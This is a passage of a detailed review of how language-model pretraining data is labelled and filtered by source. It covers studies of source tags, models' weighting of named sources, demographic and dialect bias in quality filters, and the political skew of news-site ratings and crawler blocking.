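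The effect was small, but it appeared consistently over 20 repetitions and was stronger in larger models. It also depended on how well the tag predicted accuracy. When each tag was right half the time, the model relied on whether a definition fitted the answers, not on the tags. When the tags were 95% reliable, it relied more on the tag than on the fit, so it learned some wrong definitions because they came from a usually reliable source.

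When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. This complicates the idea that it had learned to favour the reliable tag. It may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable one, though Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they cannot explain the result. They also used only toy data, and the effect largely disappeared if the person's name did not come last in the definition. Real documents often use a different order.

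*Believe It or Not* (2025) later found little sign of the effect with more realistic documents. The researchers trained models on invented documents that all supported the same false claim. They had Anthropic's model Claude edit these to look more or less credible, for example by changing the people and institutions behind the claim. The edits made little difference to how firmly the models adopted the claim, and consistency between documents and direct repetition of the claim mattered more. However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues first gave their model evidence about each tag's accuracy, while the models in the later experiment had to rely on whatever they had already learned about credible sources.

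Models may also learn about reliability without labels, if accurate sources have a recognisable style. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, 2023) propose that a model groups such sources into a "truthful persona", and that its answers depend on which persona the prompt suggests. They trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered the share to 10%. Part of the gain may come from the test's format, in which "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

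Joshi and colleagues also showed when this kind of learning should fail. They trained a small model on equations from seven named sources. Each equation used one of four symbols, and each symbol had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. Four of the sources never used the fourth symbol in training. If each of the other three sources was either truthful about every symbol or false about every symbol, the model correctly predicted how the four sources would use the fourth symbol from how they had used the first three. If each of those three was truthful about only some symbols, the model's predictions were unreliable. It even gave false answers for a source that had been truthful about all three of its symbols, because the most similar of the other three sources used the false meaning of the fourth.

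Real sources are often reliable on some subjects and not others. A medical journal, for example, may be careful about drug trials but not about history. A label with only the host's name would therefore help a model less than one that also gave the subject.

### How finished models weigh sources

Released language models have learned from a lot of text that names its sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 of these models respond when two sources disagree. They wrote pairs of tables that gave different values for one fact about an invented person, place or product, and attributed each table to an invented source. They measured how much the attributions changed the probability of each answer. Most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation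 and accounts with more followers.

Repetition easily overturned these preferences. When the same social media account's table appeared twice and the government's once, all the models preferred the account's. Putting two accounts' names above a single table had much less effect, so the models responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model with extra training and a prompt about credibility. They tested text in prompts, not in pretraining data. If pretraining works similarly, removing duplicates may do more than source labels to stop models from preferring a widely copied claim.

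Models distinguish much less between individual news sites. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site had given a certain figure, and asked again. They ran about 670,000 trials using 132 real sites whose reliability experts had rated. How far a model changed its answer had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models resisted false figures better, but were no better at distinguishing sites.

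When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before answering again, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts', so the models had some information about the sites' reliability. Rating the sites first also raised the correlation between reliability and the change of answer, but only to 0.09. The models therefore rated some sites wrongly and also gave their own ratings too little weight when answering. However, many of the questions were about national statistics or trivia, for which a site's general reputation as a news publisher may not be a good guide. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so later models may do better.

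Even an explicit statement of reliability can have the wrong effect. In one test in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the researchers told two models that a predictor had chosen a particular answer to a question with four options, and that it was correct a share *r* of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, Bayes' rule says the log-odds of the chosen answer should change by

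$$\log \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

When *r* is 25%, the predictor is only guessing, so its choice should not sway the model. When *r* is 0%, the model should rule that choice out. Both models instead moved substantially towards the predictor's choice in both cases. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found a similar weakness when models summarised two texts with instructions to ignore the unreliable one. With Reuters as the reliable source, the other text still influenced 24% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% by Llama 3.3 70B.

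These tests measure how a model uses a source named in the prompt, not how it learned from that source in training. Still, they give developers little reason to expect a model to discount a bad source just because a label identifies it.

### Labels compared with filters

Labelling has a clear advantage in coverage. In the invented example of the hospital and the forum, a developer who labels both sites keeps the 30 good forum pages that the hospital rule discards, along with the 70 bad ones. The model can then learn how patients write and distinguish it from how hospitals write.

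If a developer already knows which text is useless, however, removing it takes much less compute than keeping it with source labels. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, a model trained with labels needed 300 exposures to each useful fact to store as much knowledge as a model trained without junk stored after 100. Because seven eighths of its training text was junk, it trained on 24 times as many tokens. Real web pages are rarely as useless as the experiment's junk biographies, so keeping them probably wastes less compute, but labels do not eliminate the waste.

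Gao and colleagues come closest to comparing the methods on real text. Labels raised the average score by 1.0 point, and keeping only the 70% of documents that a classifier rated highest raised it by 0.3. But the same classifier had already been used to select the DCLM corpus, so filtering again had little room to help. The comparison shows that labels can add to the benefit of a filter, but it doesn't show whether they can replace one. A fair test would start from an unfiltered crawl and train three models: one on the whole crawl with labels, one on a filtered part without labels, and one on the same filtered part with labels.

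Source labels also have to be correct. When a site reposts an article, the label usually names the site rather than the author, so the model groups the text with the wrong pages. The result for random strings suggests that this error matters more than a misspelt or unfamiliar name. Falsely naming a reliable source could do more harm, since the model in the tag experiment learned wrong definitions because of their tag. Topic and quality labels avoid this problem because they depend on the text itself and not on where it appears, but they reflect any bias in the classifier that assigns them.

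## Audits of whose writing is removed: dialect, region and occupation

A classifier that filters or labels text can treat some people's writing worse than others', even though it has no information about the writers. Researchers check for this with an audit. They take text whose writers' traits they know or can estimate, run a filter over it, and compare how much it removes from each group. If a group wrote a share *p* of the text, and the filter removes a share *r*<sub>g</sub> of the group's text and *r* of all text, the group's share afterwards is

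$$p \cdot \frac{1 - r_g}{1 - r}$$

A filter that removes 10% of all pages but 30% of one group's pages therefore cuts that group's share of the corpus by 22%.

Web pages seldom identify their authors, so auditors have relied on a school's location, website owners' descriptions of themselves, and the dialect of the text.

### Schools in richer and poorer areas

Gururangan and colleagues audited their rebuilt GPT-3 filter with articles from American high school newspapers. They collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 schools published between 2010 and 2019. Each school's postcode linked its newspaper to census figures, so they needed no information about individual students. For 968 of the schools, they ran a regression to estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others constant.

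Newspapers scored higher if they came from larger schools, from urban areas, or from places with more graduates and more expensive homes. Each effect was small. Doubling local home values raised the average score by 1 point out of 100, and moving from a wholly rural county to a wholly urban one raised it by 6.9. But the effects add up. The regression predicts that an urban school with 1,000 students, where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $600,000, will score 12.5 points higher than a rural school with 250 students, where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $150,000. Under OpenAI's rule for turning scores into random decisions, raising a document's score by that amount, from 20 to 32.5, nearly doubles its chance of being kept, from 0.5% to 1.0%.

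The traits explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and an article's subject mattered more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The regression on schools did not control for subject, so students in wealthy cities may have scored higher partly because they wrote about politics more often.

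The skew is harder to defend because the scores were a poor measure of merit. They did not correspond to the factuality of news outlets. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, non-fiction and long fiction scored well, but poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction. On 12,100 exam essays by learners of English, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question predicted the scores far better than the marks did, and essays about advertising scored highest.

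### Occupations and the choice of reference corpus

Lucy and colleagues covered far more kinds of writer by using the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites. From each page, they extracted the site owner's interests, location and, for individuals, occupation. They then ran ten filters on another page picked at random from the same site. Four filters were classifiers with different reference corpora, and four were programs that identify English. The other two were a model of Wikipedia's wording and a set of rules about length, repetition and symbols from DeepMind's Gopher model.

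Developers set different cut-offs, so Lucy and colleagues tried two extremes, one that kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages and one that removed only the bottom tenth. If occupation made no difference, every figure below would be about 10%.

| Reference corpus | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
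| Reddit-linked pages | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

Which occupations benefited depended on the reference corpus. Using Reddit-linked pages favoured people who make games, while using Wikipedia favoured opera singers. Home inspectors scored poorly with all four corpora. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak.

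The Gopher rules use no reference corpus, but they removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages, compared with 16% of counsellors'. Some of that difference is probably reasonable, because pages that mostly show products contain little prose for a model to learn from. The rules also removed more of organisations' pages (28.3%) than individuals' (25.9%), and the other filters favoured individuals too. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors.

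### C4's word list and dialects of English

*AboutMe* does not cover race, which few people state on their websites. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* examined race through dialect, because its researchers considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to determine each author's identity. They compared C4 with a version made without the list of banned words. They sorted the pages by dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and census data on the places the tweets came from.

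The word list removed 42% of the pages that the model classed as African American English, 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. This is partly because the same word can be an insult from one speaker and friendly from another, and the list removes the page either way.

African American English would have been scarce in C4 even without the word list. Only 0.07% of the finished corpus fell into that class, and by the formula above, the share would have been about 0.11% without the list. Most of the scarcity therefore arose before the list was applied, or reflects how rarely people write this way on the web pages that crawlers collect.

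### African American Language in twelve corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, extended the audit to 12 corpora and had native speakers read some of the text. They studied African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. One of its features is the "habitual be", as in "He be driving", which describes something a person does regularly. They first used the same tweet-trained model to find documents for which AAL was the likeliest class. The results for some of the corpora were:

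| Corpus | Main selection method | Documents classed as AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Little filtering | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | Blocklist and text rules | 0.12% |
| C4 without its word list | Other text rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | Text rules and word list | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Blocklist and text rules | 0.03% |
| OpenWebText | Links that Reddit users voted for | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Quality classifier | 0.01% |
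| RedPajama | Quality classifier and curated datasets | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational classifier | 0.0009% |

The share of documents classed as AAL was about a thirtieth as large in FineWeb-Edu as in FineWeb, its parent corpus, so these documents were about a thirtieth as likely as the average document to pass the educational filter. Deas and colleagues conclude that AAL is badly underrepresented relative to the US population. But a fair share is hard to define because many AAL speakers write formal text in mainstream English.

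These shares also depend on the tweet-trained model, which was unreliable on web pages. Three native speakers of AAL, all with training in linguistics or language technology, judged 1,054 texts from C4. They found features of AAL in 45% of the texts that the model rated 0.5 to 0.6 likely to be AAL, but in only 23% of those it rated above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. After weighting each band by its size in C4, they found that about 42% of the documents above 0.5 contained AAL. The 42% removal rate in the earlier audit came from the same model, so some of the removed pages were probably not in AAL.

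Even the texts with features of AAL often misrepresented it. In the finished C4, the annotators thought 51% of such texts were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies' social media accounts or forum users imitating the dialect. Song lyrics were also common. About 12% of the documents that the model classed as AAL shared a run of eight tokens with a collection of hip-hop lyrics, and the true figure is probably higher because the method misses lyrics with altered spellings. A model trained on this text could learn a performed version of AAL that differs from everyday speech.

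The annotators judged 28.9% of the AAL texts left in C4 inappropriate for a language model to write, and 24.5% to reinforce stereotypes. They hardly agreed on which texts these were, so the percentages are unreliable. The word list removed many texts that they disliked, but it also changed the mix of grammatical features. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and much rarer afterwards. Since these features vary by region and class, the list may have removed some speakers' writing more than others'.

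### Whether filters penalise the dialect itself

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave higher average scores to what the researchers call White Mainstream English, the variety usual in schools and newspapers, than to AAL. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains very little AAL.

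This is weaker evidence of bias against a dialect than it looks. Deas and colleagues used only documents to which the tweet-trained model gave an AAL probability of at least 0.8, but annotators had found AAL in fewer than a third of such texts in C4. The filters may have been rejecting lists of search terms rather than AAL. This could also explain the exceptions, since Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia-trained classifier favours pages about music. Length may also be a cause, since the AAL documents were about a third shorter, and in the school newspaper study doubling the length raised the score by 9 points.

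A second test used transcribed conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets, which were more reliably AAL. Eleven of the filters scored the conversations highest, and twelve scored tweets above lyrics. The kind of text therefore affects the scores, but the test included no matching conversations in mainstream English, so it does not isolate the effect of dialect. A cleaner experiment would have people write the same content in both varieties.

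### Text about a group and text by its members

Some audits count mentions of people rather than trying to identify writers. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found that C4's word list was more likely to remove pages mentioning sexual orientations than pages mentioning races or ethnic groups. The researchers read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. They estimated that only 31% of all removed pages were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

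In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on sentences and documents that named people listed in Wikidata. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of the difference was intended, because the women whose mentions it removed most often were pornographic actors. Quality classifiers had the opposite effect. One trained on Reddit-linked pages removed 33.1% of mentions of Western women and 44.6% of mentions of Western men. A developer who fixed one kind of filter could therefore leave the skew from another in place, or worsen it.

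A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), covered gender identity and region. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates do not show how often the list flags such mentions in general. The rate for Central Americans was 99.3%, but a region needed only 50 sentences to be included, so a few odd documents could have produced that figure.

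Two students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of those sentences because the filters disagreed on them, which probably raised that figure. These counts also don't show whose writing a filter removes, since anyone can write about transgender people, including people hostile to them.

### Skew from the reference corpus

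At least three things cause the skew reported in these audits: the style of the reference corpus, errors in language identification, and who publishes on the selected sites.

The classifier formula given earlier shows how the reference corpus can lower a dialect's scores. Suppose texts in some dialect make up 0.1% of the crawl but 0.01% of the reference corpus, and are otherwise similar in both. A perfect classifier would score them 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.09. If the dialect were as common in the reference corpus as in the crawl, the score would be 0.5.

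Classifiers trained on a language model's ratings have a similar problem. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reproduces the instructions behind FineWeb-Edu's scores. The instructions associate an "incoherent writing style" with a score of 2, below the usual cut-off of 3. A language model might well mistake an unfamiliar dialect for incoherence. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had pages rewritten in Wikipedia's style, scores rose in all 26 subject areas they tested, so the advantage of that style is not limited to academic topics.

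### Errors in language identification

A program that identifies languages can remove a page before any quality filter scores it. Lucy and colleagues found that one such program, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove English pages from sites in Eastern Asia as from sites in Northern Europe. Names of people, places and products made some English paragraphs look foreign, while other pages did mix languages. All four programs in the study gave Asian sites the lowest scores, even after the researchers controlled for topic. A country's wealth made no significant difference.

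The errors are worse for smaller languages. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had speakers of 109 languages and language varieties label lines of real web text, then tested eight language identification programs on those lines. Older tests had overestimated accuracy for many languages, partly because they used clean text such as professional translations. For many small languages, the only training text is religious, so a program may recognise scripture but miss a forum post. The new test may also be too easy, because existing programs selected the pages that people labelled.

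Errors can also fill a small language's corpus with other text. In a manual check of a multilingual dataset, *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) found that 69% of documents labelled Asturian were in Asturian, compared with 99 or 100% for Catalan, Czech and English. *CHALIS* (2026) notes that programs often mistake a language for a more prominent relative, and that some sentences are correct in both languages, as with Czech and Slovak. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) describes a similar difficulty for French-based Creoles, which about 15 million people speak.

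*FineWeb2* (2025) describes collecting two terabytes of supposed Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers, and finding that most of it was English and German. A filter that looked for common Dagbani words removed very little, because its word list contained English words. The developers had built the list from the Dagbani Wikipedia without checking its text, which included English articles that editors had copied to translate later. After the developers cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the filter removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

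### Who publishes, and what this implies for source filters

A filter can keep only text that was published and crawled. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* estimated that 51.3% of C4's pages were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites rent servers abroad, so these figures exaggerate the gap.

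Choosing well-known sites can narrow the range of writers further. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the sites in OpenWebText supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest suppliers were British and American news outlets. They cite a survey in which 71% of Reddit users, whose votes chose the links, were men. They also cite figures showing that racial minorities made up 37% of the US population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff.

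Almost all the audits described here test content filters, and none compares removal rates under a source filter such as a blocklist or a ranking by links. The closest evidence is indirect. Reddit votes could explain why OpenWebText's share of AAL was about a quarter of RefinedWeb's, but FineWeb did not use votes and has the same share as OpenWebText. Deas and colleagues also found only 5% of the AAL documents' addresses in a list of 99,015 popular websites. A filter that accepted only those sites would remove nearly all of this text. They do not report the figure for mainstream English, so the filter might remove nearly all other text too.

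A filter based on reputation would probably favour established organisations, and so exclude some of the individuals whom content filters slightly favour. For example, a classifier can keep the site of a home inspector who writes like a journalist, but a list of approved newspapers would exclude it. But a source filter ignores dialect, so it would keep an interview in AAL on an approved site, which a content filter might drop. The audits do not show which effect is larger. Researchers could test this with the *AboutMe* data by ranking its 10.3 million hosts by centrality and comparing removal rates for each occupation and region.

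### Remedies and their problems

A developer can broaden the reference corpus. *Gaperon* found that FineWeb-Edu leaned towards science and academic writing, so it added web pages chosen by a classifier with broader quality criteria. That classifier also rewards "language correctness", which could still count against a dialect. Results for the four reference corpora in *AboutMe* suggest that a different corpus may simply favour different occupations. Good examples of AAL are also scarce, because conversation transcripts are rare online and taking examples from the crawl would bring in lyrics and imitations.

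Quotas guarantee each group a share of the corpus regardless of how its text scores, but they work only if the developer can tell which text comes from that group. If a developer used the tweet-trained model to fill a quota for AAL from C4, about 42% of the documents would contain features of AAL. A native speaker would plausibly have written only about half of those, so roughly four fifths of the quota would go to other text.

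Setting a separate threshold for each group lets in more text from groups that a classifier scores too low. This is most practical for languages, which are usually easier to identify than dialects. *propella-1* (2026) compared six European languages filtered the same way and found different levels of quality and commercial content, so a single threshold could be too strict for one language and too lenient for another. Lowering a threshold also admits more bad pages, so someone who reads the language has to check whether the extra text is worth having.

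The Olmo 3 developers used a separate cut-off for each topic, which can be done without identifying writers. Topic had some of the strongest effects on scores in both the school newspaper study and *AboutMe*, so separate cut-offs should reduce the skew between occupations, although neither study tested this. They would help less with a dialect that scores poorly within every topic.

Identifying writers more accurately would make quotas fairer, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking authors' demographic traits at scale would amount to invasive surveillance. Lucy and colleagues point out that some people may not want their writing in a training corpus at all. Deas and colleagues recommend involving speakers of AAL in choosing the text. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote in mainstream English, so speakers may want a model to understand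 their dialect without imitating it.

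## Site ratings and crawler blocking: effects on the range of viewpoints

A corpus can lose viewpoints when a developer excludes sites that experts rate as unreliable, or when publishers block AI companies' crawlers. Both are forms of selection by source, and both affect some parts of the political spectrum more than others.

### How experts rate news sites

NewsGuard, an American company, scores news sites from 0 to 100 and says a site below 60 generally fails basic standards of credibility and transparency. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an independent organisation, gives each site separate labels for factual reporting, political lean and overall credibility. Because raters use different criteria, they could easily disagree about which sites are good.

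*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings that together cover 11,520 sites. A group of professional fact-checkers rated only 60 of these sites, while NewsGuard rated 8,178. Correlations between pairs of sets, calculated on the sites they shared, ranged from 0.32 to 0.86.

To combine the sets, Lin and colleagues estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones and then calculated the first principal component. This is a weighted sum of each site's ratings:

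$$\text{PC1}_i = \sum_k w_k z_{ik}$$

Here *z*<sub>ik</sub> is site *i*'s rating on scale *k*, adjusted so that all scales have the same average and spread. The weights *w*<sub>k</sub> make the sites' totals differ as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. This one sum captured 68% of the differences between the sites' ratings, and would have captured nearly all of them if every rater had ranked the sites alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, Reuters scored 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53, Breitbart 0.30 and Natural News 0. The published scores leave out NewsGuard's ratings because of its terms of use, but including them makes little difference.

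The 68% probably overstates the agreement between independent judges. Three of the raters each supplied several scales, so part of the figure reflects raters agreeing with themselves. One of the six sets, the Iffy index of unreliable sites, also takes its entries from MBFC, according to *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026).

Raters agree more on how to rank sites than on where to set a cutoff. The fact-checkers scored 80% of the sites they rated below 0.60, while another organisation, Ad Fontes Media, scored 29% of its sites below that level. This is partly because the two rated different sites, but raters also disagree about individual sites. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, got 0.03 from the fact-checkers and 0.75 from MBFC.

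A developer may prefer a simple list of bad sites. Loth and colleagues merged two such lists into one of 2,672 sites and warn that unlisted sites are not necessarily reliable. Half of the listed sites are in a "mixed" category, which includes some that one of the original lists labelled only as "bias" or "political". A filter that dropped every listed site would therefore exclude some for their slant rather than for errors. Google's security service flagged only two of the 2,672, so a blocklist of phishing and malware sites would miss nearly all of them.

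### Predicting ratings for other sites

Experts have rated thousands of sites, but a crawl contains millions. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict Lin and colleagues' combined score from the text of each site's pages, the links between sites, and changes in both over several months around the 2024 US election. They then measured the models' average error on sites not used in training.

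| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| None (the average score for every site) | 0.167 |
| The site's name, given to a language model | 0.162 |
| Simple link features | 0.145 |
| Pattern of links around the site | 0.128 |
| Text | 0.118 |
| Text and links | 0.111 |
| Text and links over several months | 0.107 |

Kondrup and colleagues report cutting the error in predicted site scores from 0.162 to 0.107. The higher figure is for the language model they started from, which barely beat giving every site the same score. The best older method had an error of 0.145. An error of 0.107 is about a third of the distance between the *New York Times* and Fox News, and the worst prediction was wrong by about half the scale. The improved model could help decide which sites a person should check, but a developer who used it to exclude sites would make many mistakes near the cut-off.

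The link results add to Ostendorff's finding that a host's centrality is a poor guide to classifier scores. The better link model learned from a site's neighbours, and in one set of tests it did best with a range of three links. The particular sites a site is connected to therefore seem to be a better guide to its expert rating than simple features such as its number of links.

Kondrup and colleagues also trained a model to classify sites as credible or not credible, and raised accuracy from 56% to 85%. But 98% of the 662,575 labelled sites came from phishing datasets, so the accuracy figure mostly measures how well the model recognises phishing.

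Another way to rate an unknown site is to judge its articles. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites, split equally among those MBFC rated low, medium and high in credibility. A language model judged each article without being told the site's name. It used web searches to check accuracy and looked for bias, propaganda techniques and misleading headlines. A small decision tree then predicted each site's rating from the totals for its articles.

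The predictions were right for 83.4% of sites when every article counted equally, and for 88.4% when recent articles counted more. The weight of an article was

$$\frac{1}{1 + \text{years older than the site's newest article}}$$

The gain is equivalent to 15 of the 300 sites. The weighting can also cause errors when a site has few articles. The sample for act.tv had one article from 2025, with a weight of 1, and four from 2016, with a weight of 0.1 each, so the recent article accounted for 71% of the total weight. The language model misjudged that article, and the site's predicted rating rose from medium to high.

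The method also rated Fox News as highly credible, whereas MBFC rates it low. The sample contained only one Fox News article, which was accurate and neutral. In the test group that Eldifrawi and colleagues examined, all the errors were on sites with fewer than eight articles.

### What a site rating misses

The Fox News error also shows the opposite problem, because a filter based on MBFC's rating would have discarded an accurate, neutral article. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a site rating treats everything on a site as equally good, which is rarely true. They note that low-rated sites often reprint reports from news agencies such as the Associated Press, and that the *New York Times* can be slanted even when its facts are right. Highly rated sites also publish weak articles. In the sample from cbssports.com, which MBFC rates high for factual reporting, the language model classified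 16 articles as accurate, one as mixed and one as misleading.

Ratings make even less sense for sites that host many independent writers. Lin and colleagues left Medium, Blogspot, YouTube and nine other sites out of their analysis because people do not usually regard them as news sites.

A developer can use the rating as a starting estimate and then check each article. If a check passes a share *t* of accurate articles and a share *f* of inaccurate ones, the odds that an article is accurate change as follows:

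$$\text{odds after passing} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

Suppose 90% of articles on a highly rated site and 60% on a low-rated one are accurate, and a check of each article's content passes 80% of accurate articles and 20% of inaccurate ones. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an article is accurate by four. For the low-rated site, the odds rise from 1.5 to 6, so about 86% of the articles that pass are accurate, close to the 90% on the highly rated site without a check. The developer would keep 80% of the accurate articles that a site filter discards. But this requires a check that can detect errors, which most quality classifiers are not designed to do.

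The benefit to a developer of checking individual articles depends on how much accuracy varies within a site. Earlier measurements of classifier scores could not show this variation, but the article judgements from Eldifrawi and colleagues can be used to estimate it. Some of their articles came from fact-checking datasets, which over-represent disputed stories, so the sample may not reflect what the sites normally publish.

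### Why low ratings fall more often on the right

Right-leaning news sites tend to get lower ratings than left-leaning ones. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) reports NewsGuard scores for the outlets that Twitter users linked to. In a random sample, the middle half of scores ranged from 80 to 100 for links to left-leaning outlets and from 30 to 69.5 for links to right-leaning ones. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) found that the political right shared lower-rated news sources than the left in all six countries for which it had NewsGuard scores: the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, France and Italy.

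By these figures, a developer who kept only outlets scoring 70 or more would drop at least three quarters of the sample's links to right-leaning outlets and at most a quarter of its links to left-leaning ones.

Conservative critics see the gap as evidence of bias among the raters. *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* (Vazquez, 2023) reports that NewsGuard rated liberal outlets 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. The dispute concerns AI because NewsGuard sells its ratings to AI companies. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) objects that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources.

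The argument over site ratings has also reached the US government and the courts. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which takes NewsGuard's side, reports that the Federal Trade Commission acted against NewsGuard after the conservative broadcaster Newsmax objected to its NewsGuard rating, and that NewsGuard sued. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm from the commission's investigation and from a related merger settlement.

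Lower average ratings for right-leaning outlets could reflect biased raters or more errors by those outlets. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by changing who does the rating. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter users who had posted hashtags for Donald Trump or Joe Biden before the 2020 election. Eight fact-checkers and a politically balanced group of ordinary people each rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. By either set of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group. Reason, a libertarian magazine, calls misinformation a "vague, subjective, and highly contested category", but notes that the balanced panel of 970 Republicans and Democrats was meant to address that objection.

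Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined posts rather than sites. They used Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections to misleading posts. X publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Of 19,569 posts with such notes, 70% were by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as were by Democrats. Notes proposed on Republicans' posts were also more likely to meet this standard (10.4% against 6.8%). Republicans did not post more than Democrats in a random sample of posts, so posting volume does not explain the gap.

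ScienceBlog's *Fact-Checker Bias Claims Debunked* reports another study, by the Complexity Science Hub, of more than 11,000 news sources in nine countries. The study found no evidence that NewsGuard discriminated against conservative outlets, either in choosing which to rate or in rating them.

The evidence therefore suggests a real difference in the reliability of what people on the left and right shared, at least on the platforms and in the years studied. It is weaker evidence about the ratings of particular outlets, because the balanced panel rated only 60 sites and its members may have distrusted some because they had never heard of them. The panel and Community Notes both support the direction of the gap but do not establish its size, so NewsGuard's gap could be partly real and partly exaggerated.

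A cut-off based on these ratings would remove more right-leaning than left-leaning text from a corpus, even if every rating were fair. A developer could instead keep the best-rated outlets within each political group, much as the Olmo 3 team set a separate quality cut-off for each topic. This would protect the balance of viewpoints, but if the ratings are accurate, it would also let in more errors from right-leaning outlets.

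Asking a language model to rate the sites would not avoid the dispute. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite research in which models' ratings agreed only moderately with experts' ratings and favoured left-leaning sites.

### Publishers that refuse AI crawlers

Publishers also select by source when they use robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites and of 3,668 news outlets rated by MBFC, as they stood in September 2025. About 11% of the popular websites disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training text, compared with 34.2% of the news outlets. The rate among news outlets varied greatly with their politics and reliability.

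| MBFC label | Outlets that refused GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

Suppose a developer starts with equal amounts of text from neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, then removes the outlets that refuse crawling. If those outlets have as much text as the others, the neutral share falls from 33% to 19%, while the left-leaning share rises to 37% and the right-leaning share to 44%. A filter based on ratings would have the opposite effect, because it would remove mostly unreliable and right-leaning outlets.

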